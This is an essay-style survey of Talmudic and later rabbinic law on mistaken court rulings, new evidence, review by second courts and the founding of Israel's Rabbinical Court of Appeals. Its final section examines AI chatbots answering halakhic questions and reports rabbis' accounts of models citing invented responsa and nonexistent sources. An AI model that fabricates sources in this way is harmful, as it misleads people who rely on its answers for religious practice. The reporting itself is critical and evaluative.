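The tractate Horayot ("rulings") deals with a court that wrongly tells the public that something forbidden is allowed. The remedy in Leviticus 4 is a sacrifice. If the high court made the mistake and most of the people acted on it, the community brings a bull, and individuals who relied on the court do not have to bring their own offerings. The introduction to the Soncino translation in *Babylonian Talmud* lists other conditions, including that all seventy-one judges were present and none objected.

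Under the Mishnah there, the court is liable only if it cancelled part of a commandment and kept the rest. For example, the judges are exempt if they said that the Torah contains no Sabbath, but liable if they said that it contains the Sabbath and allows carrying things from a private place into a public one.

Samuel, a Babylonian contemporary of Rabbi Yohanan, restated the limit using the test for acquittals. The court is liable only for a ruling about something the Sadducees do not accept. If they do accept it, the court is exempt, because it is "a matter which anyone can learn at school". The Aramaic phrase, roughly "go and read it in the schoolhouse", is the same in Sanhedrin and Horayot, though the English translations differ.

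The editors then noted that the Mishnah's own examples seemed to fail Samuel's test, because Jeremiah 17:22 forbids carrying a burden out of one's house on the Sabbath and Exodus 34:14 forbids bowing to another god. They answered that the court's mistakes may have been narrower. Perhaps it forbade carrying out but allowed bringing in, or forbade carrying but allowed throwing. Perhaps it forbade bowing only when the worshipper stretches out his hands and feet.

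Rav Yosef asked whether a court that kept the Sabbath but allowed ploughing on it had cancelled part of the Sabbath or the whole law of ploughing. The editors' attempts to answer him from the Mishnah all fail. Rabbi Zera asked about a court that abolished the Sabbath only in every seventh year, when the land lies fallow, because it reasoned from Exodus 34:21, "in ploughing time and in harvest thou shalt rest", that there is no Sabbath where there is no ploughing. Ravina concluded that this was a partial cancellation, so the court would be liable. Scholars could therefore disagree about how much of a law a court had contradicted, even though the test sounds simple.

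The exemption seems perverse, since the court brings no offering for the more serious mistake. The school of Rabbi Ishmael explained that the judges "should have learned and did not learn", which sounds like a reason to punish them. Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht give a better explanation in *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture*. A decision that abolishes the Sabbath is so plainly wrong that it is not a real ruling. Anyone who followed it should have known better, so he cannot claim to have relied on the court and must bring his own offering.

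They find the same idea in the law of the "rebellious elder", a sage who defies the high court. The Mishnah exempts him if he teaches that there is no commandment to wear phylacteries, the small boxes of biblical texts that men bind on for prayer, but makes him liable if he teaches that the boxes should have five compartments, which contradicts the rabbis' tradition. Rashi explains that the first teaching is not a ruling, because a person can go and read the commandment in the schoolhouse. The parallel is less secure under Maimonides' explanation, which is that such a man is either disobeying a law he admits or is a heretic, whom the court punishes on other grounds.

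### Whether the Sadducee test is a stricter explicit-law error

Ben-Menahem and colleagues argue that the validity of a ruling in Talmudic law depends on whether it is correct as well as on whether the court followed the right procedure. Explicit-law errors and errors that fail the Sadducee test both fit this view. In each case, the ruling loses its force because it contradicts a text that someone can point to.

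Far fewer texts count under the Sadducee test, though. In a money case, the court reverses a judge who overlooked an undisputed saying of Rav. An acquittal on a capital charge stands even if the judge overlooked that saying or a line of the Mishnah that rests only on oral tradition. Every error that reopens an acquittal under the Sadducee test would be an explicit-law error in a money case, but most explicit-law errors would not reopen an acquittal.

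The two tests nevertheless differ. Rav Ashi's test was authority, so it covered statements that many competent judges might not have heard. The Sadducee test is based on how obvious the law is, judged by whether people who reject the rabbis' authority would still agree with it. A law can be fully settled among the rabbis and still fail the Sadducee test. The Sadducees had disappeared as a party long before the third century, so Samuel and Rabbi Yohanan were using them to represent an imaginary reader who has only the Bible.

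An acquittal that contradicts the Mishnah must stand because of the verse in Exodus, which protects a man whom the court has found righteous. The judge's authority cannot explain it, since he has no more power to overrule the Mishnah when he acquits than when he awards money. If the court ignored a verse that everybody accepts, it arguably never made a finding, so the protection does not begin. A court that ignored an oral tradition did make a finding, though a wrong one, and the accused may rely on it.

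Horayot draws a similar line for a different purpose. A court that wrongly permits some form of carrying on the Sabbath must withdraw its ruling when it discovers the mistake, since the ruling contradicted settled law. But people who followed the ruling before it was withdrawn do not have to bring their own offerings. Rava gave the mistaken ruling on Rabbi Tarfon's cow no such partial effect. That ruling contradicted only the Mishnah, and the owner who relied on it bore the whole loss, as though nobody had ruled.

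Razah argues that a litigant could have found such a plain mistake by asking around. This fits a court that abolishes the Sabbath much better than it fits the case of the cow without a womb. The cow's owner could have learned at school that the Sabbath exists, but he had asked Rabbi Tarfon about the womb because the answer was not common knowledge.

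## Who may reopen a ruling: the same court, a second court and modern appeals

In a capital case, anyone with an argument for the condemned man can make the judges sit again. In a money case, Reuben, who wrongly lost 100 zuz to Simon, has to find judges willing to reopen the ruling, and jurists have disagreed about which judges may do so. He can return to the court that ruled against him or try a second one. Since 1921, litigants in the official rabbinical courts of the Land of Israel have also had a court of appeals, which some rabbis regard as foreign to Jewish law.

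### Asking for the ruling in writing

Reuben first needs a record of what the court decided. His right to one goes back to Sanhedrin 31b, where one litigant wants the local judges and the other wants more distinguished judges elsewhere. Rabbi Elazar keeps the case in the local court, but its judges must give the second man their reasons in writing. A Hebrew study sheet from the Bnei David academy explains this as a compromise, since the local judges also send any question they cannot answer to the greater court. Yeshiva.co's *Reasons, Appeal, and Just Judgments* suggests that the written reasons were meant for other judges to check.

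Maimonides explains that litigants may demand a written ruling because they can say to the judges, "Perhaps you have erred." J. David Bleich, an American rabbi and law professor, infers that they could take the document to the Great Sanhedrin, the high court of seventy-one (Bleich (1993), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodic Literature*). More than a thousand years after that court stopped sitting, the Rema still gave litigants a right to the document so that they could appear before "a greater court" (gloss on Choshen Mishpat 14:4). Bleich concludes that the Rema recognised a right of appeal, although the Rema did not say how to decide which court was greater.

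The Rema's document contains only the claims and the decision. Joshua Falk, in the Sma, explains that the judges need not write their reasons because there is one Torah for everybody, so another court will reach the same result if the first was right. He adds that the judges must give their reasons orally if a litigant asks. Karo also tells a judge to explain his decision if he senses that the loser suspects him of bias.

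The short document is enough to show a plain error in explicit law. If it records that Dana's neighbour was an unpaid keeper, that thieves took the bicycle from his locked shed and that the court made him pay, any judge who knows the Mishnah can see the mistake. But the judges may have disbelieved the neighbour about the lock. In that case the ruling would be correct, but the document would show the same claims and decision. Falk's argument assumes that the second court would hear the same facts and believe the same people.

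The Rema also limits the right to litigants whom the court compelled to appear. According to Bleich, someone who comes voluntarily accepts the court's decision as final. Yehezkel Landau, the eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, narrowed this exception by holding that anyone who comes in answer to a summons has not come voluntarily. By contrast, Yechiel Michel Epstein wrote in the *Arukh HaShulchan* that another court may review a ruling only if the first judges give written permission, a condition that Bleich finds in no other authority.

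### Returning to the same judges

Reuben can take the document to the judges who ruled against him. Washofsky thinks that reversals in Talmudic law are meant to happen this way. If Reuben shows the judges a line of the Mishnah that they forgot, they must withdraw the ruling.

Simon may object that the judges were right the first time and are mistaken now. Rashi thought that Rav Yosef and Rav Nahman took this objection seriously, and Bleich notes that it could apply to alleged explicit-law errors as well as weighing errors. Tosafot, however, held that everybody agrees courts can reverse explicit-law errors. Their view seems better, because the objection rests on the judges' having changed their minds, and Simon can check an explicit-law error by reading the line of the Mishnah himself.

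Jurists disagreed about whether judges may withdraw a ruling because they made an error in weighing opinions. The dispute arose from Rava's request that his students bring him any objection to one of his verdicts before tearing the verdict up. Nimukei Yosef thought that Rava meant only mistakes about established law, because judges who have chosen between two opinions cannot withdraw their ruling just because they now prefer the other one. Bleich compares this to an arbitrator's award, which the arbitrator cannot change unless both sides agree. Rashbam, Rashi's grandson, thought that Rava meant mistakes in reasoning. In Bleich's view, Rashbam would let judges change their minds at least until the judgment is carried out.

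So if the tenant with the broken lock has not yet paid, Rashbam would still let his judge correct the ruling, but Nimukei Yosef would not.

### New evidence

If Reuben instead finds a receipt for the money that Simon claimed, he relies on the Mishnah's rule in Sanhedrin 3:8 that a litigant who brings evidence overturns the ruling. He is not alleging that the judges erred.

The same paragraph reports two disputes about limits on this rule. In the first, the judges tell a litigant to bring all his evidence within thirty days, and he finds some after the deadline. The Sages refuse to hear it, but Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel asks what the man should have done if he did not find it in time. In the second, the judges ask the litigant whether he has witnesses or documents, and he says no. The Sages disregard anything he produces later, while Rabban Shimon would accept it if the man had not known it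 existed.

The Talmud follows Rabban Shimon on the thirty days, so evidence brought after the deadline still counts, but it follows the Sages against the litigant who said he had no evidence. Karo adopts both decisions in Choshen Mishpat 20. The usual reason for distrusting the second litigant is that he may have forged the document or hired the witnesses after he lost. Missing a deadline raises much less suspicion. However, Karo, following Maimonides, accepts the second litigant's evidence if the witnesses later arrive from overseas or if someone else was holding the documents, since he could honestly have said that he had none.

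The Mishnah's last case is a litigant who denies having evidence, sees that he is losing, and then calls two witnesses or pulls a document from his belt. This evidence is worthless, because he evidently had it all along. Reuben should therefore be careful how he answers the judges. If he says he has no receipt, he may lose the use of one he finds at home a week later, but if he says he cannot find it, he has not denied that it exists.

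### One court does not check another

If the first judges refuse to listen, a second court may refuse too, because the Talmud says that one court does not check another. The saying comes from a discussion in Bava Batra 138b about *halizah*, the ceremony that frees a childless man's widow from her duty to marry his brother. Rava ruled that judges may not conduct it unless they know who the widow and the brother are. The Talmud's editors ask whether he feared that a later court would let the wrong woman remarry because it had not checked her identity. They answer that a later court need not investigate, because it relies on the first.

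According to Rashbam, the Sages wanted the first court to establish the parties' identities so that every later court could trust its certificate. Bleich points out that this permits later judges to rely on their predecessors, and that the Sages did not need to forbid a judge who had doubts from making his own enquiries.

The Rosh nevertheless quoted the saying to refuse a second ruling in an orphan's case. Eminent judges had already decided the matter, and he asked why anyone wanted another decision. Falk and the Shakh cite his responsum in their notes on Choshen Mishpat 19, and Falk forbids a second court to hear a claim once the first has cleared the defendant.

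Bleich traces Falk's position to a story in the Mishnah's tractate Rosh Hashanah. Rabban Gamaliel, head of the Sages at Yavneh, accepted witnesses to the new moon whose evidence seemed impossible. Rabbi Joshua therefore calculated a different date for Yom Kippur, and Rabban Gamaliel ordered him to appear on that date carrying his staff and his money, which is forbidden on Yom Kippur. Rabbi Dosa also thought the witnesses had lied, but he told Rabbi Joshua that if they examined the decisions of Rabban Gamaliel's court, they would have to examine those of every court since Moses.

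Rabbi Dosa's answer, if taken as an absolute rule, would contradict the Mishnah in Sanhedrin under which mistaken money rulings are reversed. Bleich reconciles the two by treating the answer as a presumption that qualified judges have ruled correctly. A litigant cannot ask a second court to rehear the same arguments in the hope of a better result, but he can rebut the presumption by pointing to a particular mistake. For example, Reuben may tell the second judges that the first judges overlooked a particular line of the Mishnah.

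Several earlier rabbis had drawn similar distinctions. Grossman (2022), in *Vice Precedent*, quotes Chaim Palagi, a nineteenth-century rabbi of Izmir, as holding that a second court should assume the first was right, but may overturn the decision if it examines the ruling and finds an error. Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi of the same century, had a case in which a community's minutes recorded that its late rabbi had disqualified a man from taking oaths because of a serious sin. Another rabbi wanted to set the ruling aside. Sofer refused because the minutes gave neither the facts nor the legal grounds, but said the ruling could be overturned if anyone found an error in it.

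The Rosh's responsum fits this reading, because the people who consulted him wanted a new decision on old arguments. He also allowed a second court to clear up an ambiguity in the first court's ruling. But Grossman thinks that most of the early jurists who invoked the saying used it as a prohibition. Some of them explained it by the respect due to the first court, others by the winner's right not to litigate twice. Both reasons could still apply when the loser alleges a specific error, although a winner who holds money under a void ruling has little claim to be spared a second case.

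The sixteenth-century Egyptian rabbi David ibn Zimra would have dropped the presumption altogether. He thought it belonged to earlier times, and that courts should check one another now that judges were less learned. Palagi agreed, but Jonathan Eybeschütz did not. An obvious difficulty with ibn Zimra's argument is that the second court's judges belong to the same less learned generation.

### When the first judges gave no reasons

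Ovadiah Hedaya, a twentieth-century Jerusalem judge, held that a second court can set aside a ruling if the first court's judges wrote out their reasons and those reasons are plainly wrong. If they wrote none, the second court must leave the ruling alone, because it cannot be sure that they erred.

If only a reasoned decision can be overturned, judges have a reason to write as little as possible. Bleich objects that a litigant should then have a right to reasons, since Maimonides gives him the document so that he can show an error. Yet the Rema denies him written reasons, and Karo also held in a responsum that judges do not have to supply them.

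Hedaya's rule is also too broad. In the case of Dana's neighbour, a second court could ask the first judges whether they had disbelieved him, and would need written reasons only if they had died or refused to answer. The reasons matter more for a weighing error, because without them nobody can tell whether the judge did not know the general practice or had rejected it with proofs.

### A greater court and the first judges' consent

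Rav Nahman says on Sanhedrin 33a that a court greater in wisdom and number can reverse a ruling. Few of the main authorities relied on this view, although it looks like the natural basis for an appeal. Bleich writes that Alfasi, Nachmanides and Meiri considered it rejected, and that Maimonides and Karo leave it out. Meiri and the Spanish commentator Meir Abulafia also read Rav Nahman's words in a way unrelated to appeals.

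The Rema let litigants take their documents to a greater court, but in his notes on the Tur he had twice recorded the Rosh's refusal to retry decided cases. Bleich finds the combination problematic. Bleich's own distinction between correcting an error and retrying a case could resolve the problem, if the Rema meant that a greater court may only correct an identified error.

Jurists also disagreed about whether the first judges must admit their mistake. Simeon ben Zemah Duran, the medieval Algerian rabbi known as the Tashbetz, held that a ruling can be reversed for error only if the first court still exists and someone can persuade it to admit its mistake. The commentator Mahari Katz found support for this view in Ketubot 50b, where Rav Nahman told the judges of Nehardea to reverse their own ruling, although he could apparently have reversed it himself. According to Bleich, Alfasi, Razah,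 Abulafia and the Rosh disagreed and let a greater scholar overturn a ruling for an error of law even if the judge who made it never admits the mistake.

Tashbetz's condition would leave Reuben without a remedy if his judges had died or were too proud to admit that they had forgotten a line of the Mishnah. It also fits badly with the Shakh's theory that such a ruling is void from the start, since cancelling a ruling that never took effect cannot require the judges' consent. Errors in weighing opinions are different because the first judges had the power to choose a side, and a second court that overrides their choice is using the same power again.

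For sources later than the Talmud, the Rosh made the judge's own agreement part of the definition of an explicit-law error. A greater scholar could void the ruling on Dana's bicycle without consulting the judge. But before voiding the ruling on the basket because of the Gaon's letter, he would have to know how the judge responded to the letter, or else show that the judge's objections to it were unsound.

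The Hazon Ish found a narrower power in Tosafot's comment on the Nehardea case, which he understood to mean that a judge whom the exilarch had placed over a whole country and its other judges could reverse a ruling without the first judges' consent. Bleich thinks Israel's Supreme Rabbinical Court certainly has this status. This view requires treating an appointment by a modern state, or the community's acceptance of it, as equal to one by the exilarch, but the Rema denied that a king's appointment of a judge has any force by itself.

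### Appeals before 1921

Jewish communities had set up appeals long before the twentieth century, usually by a communal enactment (*takkanah*). Bleich collects examples, mostly from the historian Simcha Assaf:

| Place and date | Who heard the appeal | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Castile, 1432 | The chief rabbi whom the king appointed | The appellant affirmed that he believed in his case, and paid the costs if he lost |
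| Italy, 1676 | Senior scholars, who asked the judges to explain their grounds | Within eight days, unless the litigants had waived appeal |
| Moravia, 17th century | An appeals tribunal | Within forty-eight hours, for at least ten gold coins. A losing appellant paid for the losses he caused |
| Petroviski in White Russia, 1777 | Unknown | For at least twenty-five rubles |
| Bulgaria, 1900 | The chief rabbi with two or more judges | Any dissatisfied litigant could have the case heard again |

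The Italian procedure is closest to what Bleich calls an appeal, because the litigants added no new arguments and the senior scholars examined only the judges' reasons. In Bulgaria the case started again from the beginning. One winner there objected that his opponent had no new claims or evidence and should not be able to make him litigate again. David Pakiano, the rabbi who considered the objection, agreed that this was the ordinary law but ruled against him, because the communities had changed that law by ordinance. Pakiano added that a second hearing did not insult the first judges, since everybody knew about the ordinance when the case began.

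Obadiah Sforno, a sixteenth-century Italian commentator, found appeals in the Bible. In Exodus 18, Moses appoints rulers of thousands, hundreds, fifties and tens, and Sforno explained that a dissatisfied litigant could go from one rank to the next until he reached Moses. Bleich doubts that this establishes a legal right to appeal, because the offices seem to have lasted only while the Israelites were in the wilderness.

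### The founding of the Rabbinical Court of Appeals

In Palestine the idea of appeals spread first among secular Zionists. The Hebrew arbitration courts they founded in Jaffa in 1909–10 had an appeals panel. Their judges were mostly laymen who followed general principles of justice and were not bound by halakhah. In June 1918 Mordechai Ben-Hillel Hacohen, one of the movement's legal activists, complained to a meeting of Zionist leaders that rabbinical courts neglected procedure and allowed no appeals. Ben-Zion Uziel, then the rabbi of Jaffa, was in the audience and was furious.

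*Weber in Jerusalem* (Schlesinger 2024) studies the argument that followed between Uziel and Haim Hirschensohn, a rabbi in Hoboken, New Jersey, who had heard about the quarrel from the press. Both concluded that the halakhah permitted a court of appeals, but Hirschensohn thought a modern state needed one, while Uziel thought it unnecessary and harmful.

Hirschensohn based his case on Rav Nahman's opinion about a greater court. He argued that earlier jurists had passed over this opinion because Jewish communities in exile relied on people's conscience to uphold the law, whereas a state needs courts whose authority comes from their office. He conceded that an appeal judge might be no better a scholar than the judge below him, but held that his appointment would be enough. Hirschensohn was bold both in reviving an opinion that the leading codifiers had dropped and in replacing its test, greater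 learning, with rank. Bleich remarks that a rejected opinion cannot serve as a clear source for the law.

Uziel replied that litigants accept a Jewish judge because they trust his learning and his wish to do justice, and that they will start to suspect him if the law assumes a higher court must check him. He compared modern litigants to merchants in a marketplace, saying that they try to deceive each other and the judge, and appeal in the hope of better luck. Pakiano had already partly answered this by arguing that a routine procedure does not single out any judge for suspicion. Uziel's view that Jewish judges hardly ever err is also hard to reconcile with the Shulchan Arukh, which has a chapter about judges' errors.

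The British had their own reasons for wanting a rabbinical court of appeals. In November 1920, a committee under Norman Bentwich, the Mandate's Jewish attorney-general, reported that Jerusalem's Jewish communities kept separate courts, with no higher authority to resolve conflicts between their rulings. The government made an appeals court a condition for giving rabbinical courts autonomous jurisdiction. When rabbis and lay delegates met early in 1921 to prepare the election of a Chief Rabbinate, Bentwich and the High Commissioner, Herbert Samuel, urged them to accept the court. The Jaffa rabbinate replied in writing that the laws of the Torah had no place for one. The assembly apparently took no formal vote on the proposal, but the new Chief Rabbinate Council founded the court within months.

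Zerach Warhaftig, who wrote on the Chief Rabbinate's enactments, reports that Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazic chief rabbi, and his colleagues accepted the arrangement partly under this pressure. The rabbinate office in Jerusalem favoured it, and Yosef Chaim Sonnenfeld led the opposition among those who rejected the Chief Rabbinate altogether. Uziel later changed his position. According to Yeshiva.co, he held that if the public wants appeals and everyone who comes to court accepts them, rabbis may adopt them even though no earlier source mentions them. He also required judges to give written reasons for their rulings so that others could evaluate them.

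Moshe Sternbuch, a leading ultra-Orthodox rabbi in Jerusalem, wrote decades later that the great rabbis had protested against the court as "nothing but an imitation of foreign legal systems". He was right about the British pressure, but the enactments in Castile, Italy and Moravia show that rabbis had approved of appeals without it, so this court's foreign origin does not make appeals foreign to Jewish law. His objection has more force against a permanent hierarchy of courts, which the Talmud does not mention. In the court's early years, some lower courts refused to carry out its directions, arguing that its judges had no precedence over them.

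### Ovadia Yosef's defence

Ovadia Yosef, who sat on the court, defended it with three arguments, which *Gray Matter III* summarises. He first argued that when the Talmud says one court "does not" check another, it is describing what courts usually did, so a court that chooses to check breaks no rule. The saying's context in Bava Batra supports him, though most of the early jurists Grossman discusses read it as a prohibition.

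His second argument was that Falk and the Shakh forbade only rehearing a case from the beginning, so a second court may still read the first court's reasons and check them for mistakes. This is the strongest of the three arguments, because it also explains the Mishnah's rule about reversing judgments. It depends on the lower courts writing reasons, which the Rema did not require.

Yosef's third argument was that the lower judges know about the court of appeals, so they issue their rulings on condition that it does not reverse them. The court of appeals had used this argument in a decision of 1973–74, along with the claim that litigants accept the rules of procedure when they come to court. Bleich objects that a conditional ruling can explain how the appeal judges confirm or cancel a decision, but not how they change part of it or substitute their own, since judges may not issue a new decision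 without hearing the parties and witnesses in person. The claim about litigants' acceptance also has a weakness, because a litigant might announce at the outset that he does not accept appeals.

The court also relied on its founding enactment. In 1941–42 a litigant who had won in the lower court argued that the appeals court's power came only from civil law, so it could not hear appeals in cases that the parties had brought to the rabbis voluntarily. The judges replied that the enactment had no such exception. In December 1944 they wrote that the enactment was binding like the law of the Torah. All these decisions concern the court's authority to hear appeals, and none of those that Bleich quotes depended on whether the lower judges had made an explicit-law error or a weighing error.

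### Regulation 135 and Sanhedrin 33a

Regulation 135 of the rabbinical courts' 1993 rules of procedure allows an appeal on the grounds of a mistake in halakhah, an obvious mistake in judgment or in determining the facts, or a procedural defect that affected the result. The 1960 rules used the same words, but the first rules, published in 1943, gave no grounds. Bleich argues that Jewish law already allows reversal for these errors, so appeals on these grounds would be legitimate even without an enactment or the litigants' consent.

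He is right about the mistake in halakhah, at least where the lower court contradicted the Mishnah, the Talmud or an undisputed rule in the Shulchan Arukh. On almost every view, courts reverse such errors in explicit law.

The second ground is harder to match. Its Hebrew term for judgment is *shikkul ha-da'at*, the Talmud's phrase for weighing opinions, and Bleich assumes that the drafters used it in the Talmudic sense. Shapira points out that in modern legal Hebrew the phrase means discretion, an official's authority to decide a particular matter. In that sense, the appeal judges would ask whether the lower court had used its discretion in an obviously unreasonable way, for example when it set a sum for maintenance. Sanhedrin 33a does not discuss that question, and a judge could make such a mistake without following either side of a dispute between authorities.

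Even in the Talmudic sense, the match depends on a disputed argument. The Rosh let a ruling stand after an error in weighing opinions. Bleich avoids this problem by citing another responsum by Tashbetz, who treated a ruling against the established practice of a judge's own locality as an error of law. Bleich acknowledges that the Shakh, Eybeschütz and Jacob Lorberbaum all rejected Tashbetz's view.

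Karo's own rules may offer a firmer basis for appeals, since under them courts reverse even a weighing error by a licensed or accepted expert. If a state rabbinical judge's examinations and appointment give him that standing, the second paragraph of Choshen Mishpat 25 is enough to justify an appeal for a weighing error, without relying on Tashbetz. A judge who follows the Rosh here, as the Shakh did, would still have to rely on the enactment.

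Sanhedrin 33a also doesn't mention mistakes of fact. Bleich relies on the Shakh and on Isaac ben Sheshet Perfet, who equated them with mistakes of law. Treating the two alike makes sense for an obvious mistake, such as misreading the date on a contract, but much less sense when the court believed the wrong witness, because the appeal judges have not heard him testify. This may be why the regulation includes the word "obvious".

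Bleich says that procedural defects are errors of halakhah. That holds when the procedure is itself settled law, such as the rule in the Shulchan Arukh that a judge may not hear one litigant in the other's absence. If the lower court instead broke a rule that the rabbinate had made for its own convenience, the appeal rests on the regulations and not on the Talmud.

If Bleich is right that any qualified court may correct an identified error, Reuben already had the right to take his line of the Mishnah to any such court, and the enactment of 1921 confined him to one.

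The time limit is another departure from the Talmud. An appellant has thirty days from the ruling, or from the day he learned of it if the court had not told him in advance when it would rule. In Yeshiva.co's *Rejection of a Late Request for Appeal*, the other side had faxed the ruling to the plaintiff's lawyer, and the plaintiff said in his defence that parts of the fax had not come through properly. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel would not let a thirty-day limit bar new evidence, and if an explicit-law error makes a ruling void, it is hard to see how the ruling could become binding after thirty days.

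In money cases the litigants' acceptance can resolve this, because a person may give up money that the law would have returned to him. The Rema recognised something similar when litigants accepted judges "whether law or error". But the state courts deal largely with marriage and divorce, and neither consent nor a deadline can make an invalid divorce valid. There, a time limit can only determine who hears the complaint and when.

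### Courts that litigants choose

The Chief Rabbinate's rules allowed no appeal if the parties had agreed at the start to a compromise or to arbitration. Bleich defends this by arguing that arbitrators need not follow the letter of the law, so departing from it is not an error. How the parties submit their dispute may now matter in more cases, since in March 2026 Israel published the Religious Courts Jurisdiction (Arbitration) Law, which concerns arbitration by rabbinical and sharia courts in civil matters outside their existing jurisdiction.

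Private rabbinical courts set their own rules for appeals. Eretz Hemdah-Gazit, an Israeli network, publishes detailed reasons for most of its rulings and allows an appeal within thirty days for an extra fee. A head of court who did not hear the case decides whether it deserves a fuller review. If it does, three heads of court hear it, and the one who granted the review may be among them. In January 2018 the network ruled on a scribe's request for leave to appeal. His customer had sued him over a Torah scroll. The customer had run into financial difficulties, tried to sell the nearly finished scroll, and shown two of its sheets to other scribes.

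Litigants in this network can waive appeal in advance, as they could in seventeenth-century Italy. A waiver saves time if the ruling is right, but if it is wrong, the loser may have given up his best chance to show other judges the mistake.

The Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court in New York, lets litigants appeal to its *av beit din*, the head of the court. *Gray Matter III*, citing Rabbi Ronald Warburg, reports that the *av beit din* has reversed some decisions. One senior rabbi hears these appeals, whereas Eretz Hemdah-Gazit would seat three. Rav Nahman's test called for a court greater in number as well as wisdom, but few jurists made that test a requirement. Litigants who accept a court's rules can also accept a single reviewer, just as they can accept a single judge.

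## Mistaken answers and decisions by AI systems

People now put questions of Jewish law to AI chatbots. Rabbis who have tried them describe the mistakes in enough detail to compare them with the two kinds of error in Sanhedrin 33a. But a chatbot is not a judge, so it is unclear whether its answer is a ruling that anyone could reverse. Similar doubts arise when a government or a company lets software decide who owes money or who gets a loan.

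### What goes wrong in the answers

In *AI for Halacha*, Daniel Mann replies to a reader who asked whether it is responsible to use AI for practical questions. Mann answers such questions for Eretz Hemdah, the institute behind the Eretz Hemdah-Gazit courts. He compares an AI model to a brilliant study partner who is new to the Torah. He has found that it can cite sources that do not exist, miss part of a question and answer a similar case instead, or rely on a single source that it understands correctly but that most authorities disagree with.

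Just before writing, Mann asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods that have one correct answer, but their answers and accuracy varied on the foods about which the authorities disagree. The test was very small.

Aharon Harel, head of the Moriah Yeshiva, had a worse experience with AI. Israel National News reports that it gave him invented information almost every time he asked a complex question, including references to nonexistent responsa with believable book titles. He still uses AI nearly every day, "because it gets half the things right".

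A project called HalachaBench has tried to measure AI models' knowledge of Jewish law. Kipa's *הבינה המלאכותית נבחנה במבחני הרבנות* (2026), a Hebrew news report, describes the method. The organisers took 60 questions from five exam papers that Israel's Chief Rabbinate set for rabbinical candidates in autumn 2026. The papers covered menstrual impurity, marriage, ritual baths, prayer and blessings, and the agricultural commandments. Each model answered every question three times, without books or the internet. Green Prophet, an environmental news site, reports that the project tested 17 models.

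| Model | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 |

Grok, from xAI, scored only about 22 or 23 on HalachaBench, according to *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026), NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report of an interview with the organisers. The organisers called the top score excellent even by human standards. The models did best on prayer and tithes, which have a more formal, almost mathematical structure, and worst on marital relations and family purity.

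There are good reasons to treat the scores cautiously. The Rabbinate publishes no answer key, so Claude Fable 5.1, which came first, wrote the marking scheme. Other models reviewed the scheme, and GPT-6 Astra, which came second, marked the answers. The organisers checked about 2,000 of the scheme's sources against Sefaria's library, but no rabbi reviewed the scheme or the answers. NEWSru.co.il reports that the organisers also compared marks from different systems to guard against bias, but this helps only if the systems do not make the same mistakes.

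The score also measures completeness, and an older OpenAI model beat a newer one because it gave fuller answers. A candidate can reach the right conclusion and still lose marks for leaving out a medieval opinion, so a score of 79.7 does not mean that one ruling in five was wrong. The score also does not contradict Harel, since a model may do well on examination questions and still invent a responsum when he asks about something unusual. Avraham Stav, a rabbi whom Kipa quotes, wanted to know how the models would do with access to books and the internet.

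### Sorting the mistakes

Suppose Miriam describes the mark on her chicken's lung to a chatbot, and it answers that the bird is forbidden. If the answer is wrong, the error may be in explicit law or in weighing opinions, as Rabbi Levi's could have been.

Mann's complaint about answers drawn from one source is very close to Rav Papa's example, except that Mann counts opinions, whereas Rashi counted what judges do. If Karo or the Rema has already decided the dispute, Bacharach would call the mistake an error in explicit law.

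An AI system that answers the wrong question is more like Sherira's judge, who compares a case to the wrong root. A chatbot might overlook that Dana's neighbour had borrowed her bicycle and answer as though he were looking after it as a favour. The Mishnah makes a borrower pay if the item is stolen, so this would be an explicit-law error on any definition.

Citing an invented source is neither an error in explicit law nor an error in weighing opinions. The jurists classified a ruling by whether it contradicts the law, and a ruling that cites an invented responsum may still be correct. An invented source matters more when somebody relies on it to depart from an accepted view. The Rosh allowed a judge to overrule a Gaon if he had proof, but a judge whose proof is an invented responsum has no grounds for doing so.

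Miriam may also have described the mark badly. If so, the chatbot's answer could be right for the lung she described and wrong for the one on her table. This is like Rabba bar bar Hana's ruling when his eye hurt.

### Is the answer a ruling?

If the chatbot's answer is not a ruling, there is nothing to reverse, and Miriam can ask a rabbi. Mann separates halakhic information from *psak*, a ruling on a new question or on one with conflicting considerations. People have always asked knowledgeable friends for information, and he thinks they may one day trust AI for it. A *psak* needs human scholars, because under Deuteronomy 17 hard cases go to them, and in the story of the oven of Akhnai their decision outweighed even a sign from heaven.

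Harel divides the work into four tasks. He would use AI to find sources if someone checks them in the books, but would not let it decide between authorities. He accepts it only as a starting point for applying the law to complex cases and for developing new law. When he found nothing explicit in the Shulchan Arukh on one question, he got a useful direction from AI, then studied the earlier authorities and consulted another rabbi.

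In his view, better accuracy would not make AI an authority, because a rabbi needs reverence for heaven. Harel says he is afraid of misleading the people who ask him. The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning* reports that Sefaria's own AI assistant avoids the problem because its makers built it to find sources, not to answer halakhic questions.

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Abraham argued in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* that there is no objection in principle to AI rulings. Rabbis today, unlike the ancient high court, have no formal authority, he argues. People rely on them because they are experts who are probably right, and a machine could be an expert too. He suggested testing AI on the rabbinical examinations and having rabbis evaluate its rulings. HalachaBench has since tested AI on the examinations.

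Abraham was answering two other rabbis, Yaakov Ariel and Yuval Cherlow. Ariel had said that halakhah depends on human common sense, and had quoted Menashe Klein, who preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake to one checked by a computer that did not. Abraham calls Klein's preference absurd. Cherlow had argued that a rabbi adapts his answer to the person who asks. Abraham replies that a rabbi should explain the permissible options and the drawbacks of each, and let the questioner choose.

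Abraham's argument works better for finding the law than for letting a mistake about it stand. The best explanation for why a weighing error stands is that the judge had the power to choose between two open opinions. An expert without that power can only tell people which opinion he finds more convincing. If he has overlooked the general practice, they have no reason to be bound by him. Abraham may accept this, since he says that nobody is obliged to obey today's rabbis, but in that case a mistaken AI answer never stands merely because the AI gave it.

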